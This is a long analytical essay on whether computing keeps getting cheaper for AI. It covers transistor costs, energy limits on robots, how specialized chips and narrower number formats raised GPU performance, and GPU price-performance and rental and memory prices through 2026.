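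Higher density does not always make transistors cheaper, however. The cost of a transistor is the price of a square millimetre of finished chip divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new manufacturing process doubles the density but makes each square millimetre 60% more expensive, each transistor costs 20% less. If the price of a square millimetre also doubles, the buyer saves nothing. Brooks gave two reasons in 2017 to expect cost to fall more slowly than density rose. A new chip factory cost about $7 billion, and it was uncertain whether 5-nanometre chips would be economically viable even if engineers could make them. Neither is a measurement of cost per transistor, and the factor of 15 was calculated without prices.

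The price of an operation also depends on how many transistors it requires. The TPU works with 8-bit numbers and omits the branch-prediction hardware of a general-purpose core. It completes about 100 times as many multiplications and additions per clock cycle as Hennessy and Patterson expected from a single general-purpose core. If transistors stopped getting cheaper, operations could still get cheaper as long as designers found ways to perform them with fewer transistors. Such savings are finite, so a lasting halt in the decline of transistor prices would eventually affect accelerators too.

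Some engineers reject the premise that Moore's law has ended. Heck (2026), in *Today's AI business models are so 19th century*, says that chips still improve by a factor of two every two years and will do so for another two decades. Between 2000 and 2018, the density of Intel's processors grew more slowly than that. But Heck and Patterson disagree less than they seem to, since a doubling every 3.5 years can be described as either a slowdown or continued exponential growth.

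### A power socket and a battery

Brooks's claim about power is partly right. Since Dennard scaling ended, designers have had to slow chips down or leave parts of them switched off to prevent overheating. But the energy needed for the same calculation has kept falling every year.

For a data centre, power is mainly a financial constraint, and an owner who wants twice the computation can pay for twice the power. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 2,500 watts that Brooks gave for a car's computers would cost 25 cents an hour, or about $2,200 for a year of continuous use, excluding cooling.

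Higher spending can make up for the end of falling prices in a data centre, but on board a robot only better efficiency gives more computation, because the battery limits the power available. If a small robot used no energy to move, a one-kilowatt-hour battery would run computers drawing 2,500 watts for 24 minutes, or computers drawing 20 watts for 50 hours. A larger battery would make the robot heavier, so it would need more energy to move.

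Cutting 2,500 watts to 20 would take a 125-fold improvement in efficiency, or about seven doublings. At the rate Koomey and Naffziger found after 2000, one doubling every 2.6 years, that would take 18 years from Brooks's essay, until about 2037. At the pace before 2000, it would have taken 11. If the slower trend had continued, the car's 2019 workload would need around 390 watts by 2026. Switching to specialized chips could shorten the wait considerably, since the first TPU did more than 80 times as much work per joule as a general-purpose processor. Brooks did not give a source for the 2,500-watt figure or say which chips it was based on. His comparison with the brain is also loose, because a brain and a car's computers do different things.

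Brooks (2026) has since restated the case for robots in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He writes that the batteries of humanoid robots last for minutes rather than hours. He does not separate the power used by the motors from the power used by the computers, so this is evidence that power is limited, but not of how much of it computing uses. He also points out that the largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. These weights fill more than a terabyte of memory, which is far too expensive for a phone or for the cheaper chips in robots.

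The memory a model needs depends on how many bits each weight takes. A model with 300 billion weights fills 1.2 terabytes at 32 bits per weight but 150 gigabytes at 4 bits. Hennessy and Patterson reported in 2019 that trained networks regularly ran on 4-, 8- or 16-bit numbers. Even 150 gigabytes is a lot for a small robot, whose designers would probably choose a smaller model. Edwards describes one in *A Bitter Lesson*, from Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz, with 7 billion weights that would fit into 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. Hochreiter argues that its memory and computing needs stay constant as the input gets longer, which would suit robots.

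Another option is to run the large model in a data centre and have the robot send it questions, but then the robot depends on a connection and quick replies. The driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, had a similar problem in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross a junction where the lights are out. Brooks recounts that these requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions. The bottleneck was probably people rather than computers, but a robot that relied on distant computers could get stuck in the same way.

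So the objection still applies to machines that carry their own power and have to act without help, because their designers work with a nearly fixed amount of computation for years at a time. Sutton accepted the case for human knowledge under that condition, although designers could use the knowledge to make a learned model smaller instead of to write rules about the task.

### From slowing chips to growing bills

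Other computer scientists raised the hardware problem without mentioning Sutton. Conte, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Computing's Foundation of US Industry & Society*, asked how anyone would deliver the next hundredfold improvement in computing at similar or lower cost, and whether AI could make its next leap without it. For decades, they wrote, programmers could ignore hardware because each new generation of chips ran the same software faster. They expected further gains from approaches such as accelerators and less exact arithmetic, but these approaches don't speed up existing software and require new chips and new programs, often designed together.

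Conte and colleagues were arguing for government investment, which gave them a reason to stress the difficulties. Still, their version of the objection is harder to answer than Brooks's, because they claim only that progress no longer comes to people who simply wait for it, not that it has to stop. Sutton's word "inevitably" better describes the earlier period, when waiting was enough.

Later versions of the objection are more about money and electricity than chips. Edwards applies Gordon Moore's warning that "no exponential is forever" to language models, whose developers were trying to secure electricity from nuclear power stations. Brooks wrote in 2026 that training a new model costs billions of dollars and requires major investment in power generation. He attributes this to the amount of computation developers use, not to a slowdown in chips, and expects the expense to drive researchers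 towards new kinds of artificial neurons and new ways of training them. He doubts that a clear winner will emerge by 2036. If one does, it may well be another general method in Sutton's sense that gets more out of each operation.

Spending on computing can grow even while computing gets cheaper. In the abstract of a 2018 talk published by O'Reilly, Patterson predicted that chips and supercomputers for machine learning would improve even faster than Moore's 1965 forecast of a doubling every year. Patterson and Brooks drew opposite conclusions about AI hardware from the same slowdown in ordinary processors. But Patterson also wrote that leading researchers' demand for training compute was growing tenfold a year.

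If chips doubled in performance every year at the same price, the remaining factor of five would have to come from buying more chips or running them for longer. That factor would account for 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A university department with a fixed budget could buy twice as much computation every year, but its computing power relative to the largest projects would fall by a factor of five each year.

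## How specialized chips kept performance rising

Patterson could expect AI hardware to improve quickly while ordinary processors stalled, because an ordinary processor spends almost none of its energy on arithmetic. *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) identified power, not the number of transistors, as the main limit on further performance and concluded that progress would require specialized engines. Bill Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, reproduced Horowitz's energy figures for 45-nanometre chips in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

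| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Add two 8-bit integers | 0.03 |
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from main memory | 640 |

Reading one number from main memory takes as much energy as about 170 multiplications. Handling an instruction also takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself. Before a processor can add two numbers, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, while keeping track of the other instructions in progress. For one ARM processor core, Dally gives 250 pJ per instruction, compared with 0.032 pJ for adding two 16-bit integers, so the addition takes about 1/8,000 of the energy.

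A chip for neural networks can avoid most of this overhead because its work is regular. It can do many multiplications per instruction and use each number many times after reading it.

### Matrix units

GPUs have simpler cores than general-purpose processors, and Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 pJ. If the instruction multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds a third, the arithmetic takes 1.5 pJ, so 95% of the energy is still overhead. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units that multiply whole matrices. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 matrices and added a third, which takes 64 multiply-adds, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Dally puts the arithmetic of such an instruction at 110 pJ, while the overhead stays at 30 pJ. The energy per multiply-add therefore falls from 31.5 pJ to about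 2.2 pJ, a 14-fold reduction.

Dally's slide shows overhead falling from 2,000% to 22%, which makes the drop look larger than it is. The first figure compares overhead with the arithmetic alone, while the second seems to be a share of the total. As a share of the total, overhead falls from 95% to 21%.

Google's first TPU used a much larger matrix unit called a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 simple cells. Each cell multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running sum. The chip first loads one of the network's weights into each cell. The inputs then enter from one side and move across one cell per clock cycle, while the running sums move down and come out at the bottom. Since each input passes through a whole row, the chip reads it once and uses it 256 times. By Horowitz's energy figures, even a 640 pJ read from main memory would then add only 2.5 pJ to each multiplication.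 The grid performs 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle, or 92 trillion operations a second at 700 million cycles a second, counting each multiply-add as two operations.

The TPU's 29-fold speed advantage over a general-purpose processor comes from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues at Google. They timed six neural networks from Google's own services on chips of about the same age. The TPU was also about 15 times as fast as Nvidia's K80 GPU.

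These are measured speeds rather than theoretical peaks, but Google was judging its own chip. The TPU used 8-bit numbers while its rivals mostly used 32-bit ones, so part of its advantage came from the number format. Google also needed fast replies, which kept the GPU from working at its best by processing many requests together. Slow memory also held back the TPU, which Jouppi and colleagues estimated would have been three times as fast with the GPU's memory.

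### Narrower numbers and skipped zeros

AI chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit, and now 4-bit. Narrower numbers need less memory and smaller multiplier circuits, and they take less time to move. The size of a multiplier circuit grows with roughly the square of the number of bits, much as multiplying by hand takes one step for each pair of digits. In Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules of energy, about 16 times as much as multiplying two 8-bit integers.

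Using 4-bit numbers reduces accuracy, since each can take only 16 values. According to Dally, rounding to evenly spaced 4-bit values can change a number by up to 33%, compared with 9% if the spacing is logarithmic. Giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor also helps, because the 16 values then only have to cover the range of that group.

With such techniques, 4 bits are often enough. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 84 on MMLU-Pro in Nvidia's 4-bit format, compared with 85 in its developers' 8-bit version. The company also reports that the large model Llama 3.1 405B trained 1.9 times as fast with 4 bits as with 8. Some 4-bit formats work less well than others. In one training comparison, a rival format needed 36% more text to reach the same result. A format that doubles training speed but needs 36% more text saves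 about a third of the training time instead of half.

Chips can also skip multiplications by zero. Nvidia's Tensor Cores have been able to do this since 2020 if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. The chip stores the other two along with their positions and does half the multiplications. Developers can create this pattern in a network by setting its smallest weights to zero, but a network without the pattern gains nothing.

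### Larger chips, faster memory and more power

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern onto silicon, and their equipment limits how large a single chip can be. Nvidia's Blackwell generation of 2024 gets around this limit by joining two maximum-size chips into what software treats as one GPU. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, gives the speed of the connection between them as 10 terabytes a second. The second chip roughly doubles the arithmetic the GPU can do, but also doubles the silicon Nvidia has to manufacture for each one.

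In 2016 Nvidia began equipping its data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. The H100, from 2022, can read 3.4 terabytes a second from this memory, and the Blackwell B200 can read 8. Links between GPUs doubled in speed over the same period, from 0.9 to 1.8 terabytes a second. Nvidia now connects 72 GPUs in a single rack, so developers can spread a large model across all of them.

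Even so, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic performance. Among the fastest Nvidia GPUs of each year from 2007 to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance grew by 68.7% a year and memory bandwidth by 29.6%. Over a decade, these rates would multiply performance by about 187 and bandwidth by about 13.

An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one 16-bit number from memory. When a language model generates text for a single user, each step reads every weight but uses it for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators avoid much of this waste by serving many users at once, so the chip uses each weight many times after reading it.

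Chips have also become faster by drawing more power. The power rating of the fastest GPU rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The trend in power accounts for about 16% of the growth in 16-bit performance over the whole period, measured on a logarithmic scale, but for far more in some generations. Earlier slides by Dally, published by the local computing society OC ACM, list 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 400 watts for the A100 of 2020. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion at 700 watts. Performance rose 3.2-fold but performance per watt only 1.8-fold, so extra power supplied almost half of the gain.

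### Dally's thousandfold gain

In 2023 Dally reported that Nvidia's latest GPU ran trained networks a thousand times faster than its GPU of ten years earlier. People call this trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* credits IEEE Spectrum with the name. Dally broke the gain down into four factors. He updated them in 2024, when he put the total gain at 5,000-fold over twelve years. The table shows each factor's share of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

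| Source of the gain | Factor in 2023 | Share | Factor in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 | 40% | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 37% | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 13% | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 10% | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chip area | – | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | | 4,800 | |

The first set of factors multiplies to exactly 1,000, which is close to the increase on Dally's chart, from 3.94 trillion operations a second for the K20X to 4,000 trillion for the H100. Better manufacturing accounts for only 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The other three factors alone would have made the chips 400 times as fast.

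The factor of 16 for number formats is less certain. The Next Platform attributes a factor of only 4 to narrower numbers, since 8 bits are a quarter of 32, and a factor of 100 to architecture. Dally's 16 fits Horowitz's energy figures, in which an 8-bit multiplication uses about a sixteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one. But Dally's update adds only a factor of 2 for halving the width again, where the same reasoning would give 4. The split between number formats and architecture therefore depends partly on how the gains are classified, though both versions attribute the same factor of 2.5 to manufacturing and clock rates.

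The thousandfold gain also compares 32-bit arithmetic at the start with 8-bit arithmetic at the end, and the final figure counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Excluding those operations, an H100 performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit or 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The K20X had no special hardware for 16-bit numbers and processed them at its 32-bit speed, so the gain at 16 bits is about 250-fold.

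That amounts to eight doublings in ten years, or one every 15 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same pace, a doubling every 1.32 years, for the fastest GPUs. They consider Huang's law inflated because it combines number formats, and they find it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

Even the 250-fold gain compares theoretical peaks, which a chip reaches only if every arithmetic unit is busy on every cycle. Dally also gave results from MLPerf, an industry test that times the training of whole networks. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier, but better software had already made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as it was then. If both maxima come from the same network, the new chip itself contributed a factor of about 2.7, compared with a 3.2-fold rise in peak 16-bit performance.

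Peak performance figures also leave out the growth in power use. Dally's 2024 slides give a 5,000-fold gain in performance but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies that a GPU drew about four times as much power at the end of the period as at the start.

### Do the chips lock in one kind of network?

Some special-purpose chips tie the hardware to one network design, as Brooks objected. Dally's list of research accelerators includes one from 2017 for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an entire image. But most developers use chips that they can program for other designs. Nvidia's GPUs ran convolutional networks in 2012 and later ran transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores in the same year that researchers published the transformer, so its engineers almost certainly did not design the cores for transformers.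 The chips suited both network designs because both consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

Sara Hooker made a broader version of the charge in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers knew how to train them in the 1980s, but they did not take off until GPUs, developed for video games, turned out to suit them. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to convolutional networks, may have been held back because their operations run poorly on existing accelerators.

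Dally's energy figures suggest that a method unable to arrange its arithmetic as matrix products would use about 31.5 pJ for each 16-bit multiply-add, instead of 2.2 pJ. It would have to perform one-fourteenth as many operations to match the energy use of a method that can.

Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on hardware designed for them. It is compatible with Sutton's claim that methods win by exploiting more computation, but it adds the condition, which Sutton did not discuss, that the computation must be of a kind that manufacturers make cheap. The winning methods of the past decade may therefore owe part of their success to matrix units as well as to their generality.

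Chips and models have also become more closely matched. The H100 includes what Nvidia calls Transformer Engine. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, argues that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shaped parts of its model to suit the H100's generation of GPUs, and that Google's TPUs struggle to run it. Specialized chips can accept more than one design, contrary to Brooks's claim, but changing designs can be expensive once developers have tuned a model to a particular chip.

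### Can specialization outlast smaller transistors?

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff doubted that specialization could replace transistor scaling for long. They argued that much of the benefit of specialization comes from finding the best way to use a chip's transistors for one problem. If the number of transistors stops growing, designers eventually run out of better arrangements.

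According to an article by SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, Bitcoin-mining chips calculate the same fixed function over and over, and their design barely changed after a few one-time improvements. Graphics chips, the article's other example, get faster mainly by adding parallel units, which takes more transistors.

Their argument qualifies Dally's 13%. Matrix units take up space on a chip, and smaller transistors made much of that space available. Dally seems to count the speed and efficiency of smaller transistors under manufacturing, but the arithmetic that fills the extra space under complex instructions. Smaller transistors therefore contributed more than his factor of 2.5 suggests, though we can't tell how much more from his breakdown.

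*Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) cites Fuchs and Wentzlaff's figure of up to 100 billion transistors for a 5-nanometre chip, not all of which could run at once without overheating. Nvidia lists 208 billion for Blackwell, which uses more silicon by combining two chips, each with a count close to that figure at 104 billion.

In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth described a cycle that had funded the computer industry's progress for decades. Better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements, and all users shared the benefits.

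Specialized chips rarely made sense while general-purpose chips were improving quickly. A specialized chip that starts out ten times as fast as a general one loses its lead in 5.5 years if general chips improve by 52% a year, but stays ahead for 78 years if they improve by 3% a year. According to a break-even calculation quoted in the forum thread *Specialized processors are seemingly overtaking general purpose chips*, an application with a market of about 83,000 processors needed a 100-fold speed-up to justify a specialized chip in 2000–2004, but only a twofold speed-up in 2008–2013.

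Thompson and Spanuth expected general-purpose processors to improve even more slowly as large users left for specialized chips. Applications too small to justify their own chips would fall behind. AI has avoided this problem because its accelerators have an enormous market of their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues put Nvidia's market value at $4.5 trillion in early 2026.

Scientific computing has benefited less. It often needs 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit performance of Nvidia's fastest GPUs has fallen since the H100, while 16-bit performance has kept rising. Thompson and Spanuth expected a split between general-purpose and specialized chips. That split has appeared among accelerators too, where the needs of AI have displaced those of other users.

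### Dettmers and Fu on what remains

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who has researched narrow number formats, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". He thought performance per cost had peaked around 2018. In his view, the later gains came from features that manufacturers can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware for moving data, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He expected the remaining gains from better racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

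His dates are partly wrong. Del Sozzo and colleagues date Nvidia's addition of hardware for 16-bit numbers and high-bandwidth memory to 2016 and Tensor Cores to 2017, all before the supposed peak. But his point about features that work only once is sound for number formats. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Dettmers says his own experiments have already identified the best formats, so further changes would only trade memory against speed.

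The record since 2022 supports him more than Nvidia's headline figures suggest. The table compares the H100 with the B300, a Blackwell GPU from 2025, and leaves out the multiplications by zero that the chips skip.

| Measure | H100 | B300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations (trillions a second) | 2,000 | 4,500 | 2.25 |
| 8-bit operations per chip of silicon | 2,000 | 2,250 | 1.13 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | 1,100 | 1.57 |
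| 8-bit operations per watt (trillions a second) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.43 |
| Operations in the narrowest format | 2,000 (8-bit) | 14,000 (4-bit) | 7 |

The B300 is seven times as fast as the H100 when it uses its narrowest number format. When both use the same format, it is 2.25 times as fast, and each of its two chips is only about 13% faster than the H100. Most of the remaining gain came from narrower numbers, more silicon and more power, though energy efficiency also improved by 43%.

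Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is harder to reconcile with Dettmers's forecast. The company announced in 2025 that a rack of Rubin chips would perform 3.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, again without skipping zeros. For 16-bit numbers, which need more transistors, the gain is probably closer to twofold. HotHardware reported in August 2026, in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, that Nvidia had begun to ship the new systems. Even a twofold gain that didn't come from narrower numbers would be a meaningful improvement. But the announced figure is a peak for a whole rack, and we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from extra power.

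Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI company Together AI, replied to Dettmers's essay a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's peak performance, and that running trained models often uses less than 10%. Fu expects large gains from better software, from designing software and hardware together, and from training with 4-bit numbers. He also points out that current models were built on older hardware, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest chips. Together AI has a commercial interest in this view, but one would expect low utilization because memory is so much slower than arithmetic.

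In their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers stressed the time and energy needed to move data, and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused. Better software can reduce the number of trips to memory, but each trip still takes time and energy. The gains from better software are also limited. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% would double the useful work of every existing chip, and reaching 100%, which real programs do not, would multiply it by five. At the rate the fastest GPUs have improved since 2007, a fivefold gain equals about three years of progress in peak 16-bit performance.

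## What a dollar of computing has bought since 2019

A faster chip makes computing cheaper only if its speed rises by more than its price, and Nvidia's chips have become much more expensive as they have become faster. Sutton's premise, taken literally, is that the cost of an operation keeps falling exponentially. Judging by purchase prices, this held from 2019 to the end of 2025, though costs fell more slowly than he assumed. In 2026 it no longer held for people who rent their computers.

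### Two ways to measure price-performance

The most detailed estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. One method compares successive generations of chips at their release prices, as in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. In a related comparison of leading GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of an eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so each GPU's price includes a share of the cost of the server and the links between the chips.

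Epoch AI's second series reflects which chips people bought, which release prices don't show. Epoch AI estimates the combined performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides it by what their buyers paid. The series covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. This was still the headline figure on Epoch AI's dashboard, *Trends in AI*, in November 2026.

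The 49% is the slope of a line fitted to twelve quarters of data, and the fit is not close. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which went from nothing in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. By then the move was mostly over, and the final quarter's gain was only 2% or 3%. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or about 40% a year.

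The series mostly records one change of hardware generation. A line fitted to the first six quarters would have made progress look nearly stopped, while one fitted to the last six would have made it look faster than ever. The 2.5-year doubling time is a safer guide to the long run because it covers several generations.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Buyers have paid higher prices for part of the growth in speed since 2016, when the P100 was Nvidia's leading data-centre GPU. The GB300 is the 2025 version of Blackwell that Nvidia combines with its own general-purpose processors. According to Epoch AI, it delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much performance.

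Over nine years, performance per chip grew by about 80% a year and price by 21% a year, so annual growth in performance per dollar was 49%. The match with the figure for 2023 to 2025 is a coincidence. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for 32% of the gain in performance per chip. Looking only at the speed of the fastest chip therefore considerably overstates how much the cost of computation has fallen.

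The two chips also work with numbers of different bit widths. Epoch measures performance as operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as wide scores no higher. For example, 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second both come to 16,000 trillion bit-operations a second.

A chip scores higher in a narrower format if halving the width of the numbers more than doubles its speed. The B300, which is closely related to the GB300, is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so it scores higher at 4 bits. Epoch's prices suggest that it used the 4-bit rating for the GB300. Judging from the P100's price of $5,700 in 2016, or about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, the GB300 cost around $42,000. Epoch rates the GB300 at 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at $26,000, which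 implies about 3.8 times the H100's performance. That is much closer to the B300's advantage over the H100 with 4-bit numbers (seven times the operations at half the width, or 3.5-fold) than with 8-bit numbers (2.25-fold).

For a developer who needs 8-bit precision, the gain since the P100 would be about 24-fold, or 42% a year, instead of 37-fold. The GB300 would then offer only about 40% more computing per dollar than the H100.

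The results are much worse in plain 32-bit arithmetic, which is what Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* measures. That series covers GPUs that developers have used to train major AI models or that manufacturers designed for machine learning, and it doesn't count gains from narrower formats. Epoch AI lists 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second for Nvidia's H200 and 80 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300. At $26,000 for the H200 and $42,000 for Blackwell Ultra, the newer chip performs about 26% fewer of these operations per dollar.

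These ratings leave out the matrix units, so the drop matters to few AI developers. But a scientist whose program needs ordinary 32-bit arithmetic got less of it per dollar from the newest chip than from its predecessor. The cost of an operation has kept falling mainly for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use, and only as long as the networks can work with numbers of fewer bits. In its overview, Epoch agrees with Dettmers that number formats have little or no room left to shrink.

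Peak arithmetic can also understate progress. Running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with a language model, depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that capacity for such work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The average unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

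### What the price includes

Sutton wrote about the cost of computation, but these series measure the price buyers pay for it. The difference is the profit of the companies that supply it, mainly Nvidia. If Nvidia raises its margin, prices fall less than production costs do.

Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI values those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Some of the TPU's lead comes from Nvidia's profit margin, and a customer who rents a TPU also pays Google a margin.

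This treatment overstates the level of the series but not its growth. Calculated from the institute's table for Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips alone, performance per dollar rose 2.8-fold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last of 2025, slightly more than the 2.5-fold rise for all chips. Buyers' performance per dollar also varied widely around the average. Nvidia's H20, a model for the Chinese market, offered about a seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar.

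A chip also needs a server, a building and electricity, though electricity is a small share of the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion and its operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. Over five years, operating costs come to about 11% of the total, and electricity is only part of them.

The cost of buildings and cooling depends mostly on power, so the cost per operation falls as chips become more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of leading systems rose by 34% a year, about as fast as performance per dollar over the long run. Including everything around the chip would therefore make each operation much more expensive, but probably wouldn't much change how fast its price falls.

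### Rents and memory prices in 2026

Many researchers rent their chips, and rents depend on supply and demand as well as on what a chip costs to make. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At those prices, a $1 million grant would have rented an H100 for 588,000 hours in October but only 426,000 in March. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Blackwell chips made computation cheaper.

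SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies that rent chips or rent them out. Its index covers contracts, which make up most of the market, while other indices follow short-term rentals or advertised prices. The figures are hard to combine, and in the first quarter they moved in opposite directions. The Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites data from Ornn, a trading platform for computing, showing that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering.

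By autumn, short-term rents had risen too. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that Ornn's price for an H100 was $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. In October the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published rent increases since January, based on Ornn's data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives them as 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100, while the Russian report gives 143%, 111% and 54%. In Asianet Newsable's article, 143% is the largest gap between actual rents and what normal depreciation would predict, so the Russian report may have mixed up the two measures. Both reports show that even the A100, from 2020, cost more to rent than in January.

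Advertised prices are more mixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks listings from 75 providers and groups chips by age. The percentages in the table are calculated from the prices.

| Hourly rent | From | To | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| H100, Ornn's price | $2.69, August 2026 | $3.28, September 2026 | +22% |
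| Chips from 2024 and later, advertised (Sarı) | $2.12, October 2024 | $5.45, November 2026 | +157% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, advertised (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 | +19% |
| Older chips, advertised (Sarı) | $1.77, October 2024 | $1.06, November 2026 | −40% |

Prices for the newest group probably rose partly because providers changed which chips they list, since the group includes consumer graphics cards as well as the B300. Advertised prices can also be well above what people pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53, though the two samples are not directly comparable.

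Renters could not avoid the price increase by switching to newer chips. In September a B200 cost 2.06 times as much to rent as an H100 and could do about 2.25 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second, so a dollar bought only about 9% more arithmetic on the B200. When chips are scarce, owners of old ones can charge almost as much per operation as owners of new ones.

Memory became more expensive at the same time. DRAM is computers' ordinary working memory, and manufacturers stack DRAM chips to make high-bandwidth memory for accelerators. In the third quarter of 2026, worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more bits, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026). The average price per bit must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. The price of one common DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September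 2026.

The rise in DRAM contract prices then slowed. Prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and the market researcher TrendForce forecast a 20% rise for the fourth (ITHome, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). In late November, TrendForce expected prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028 (UDN, *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下*, 2026).

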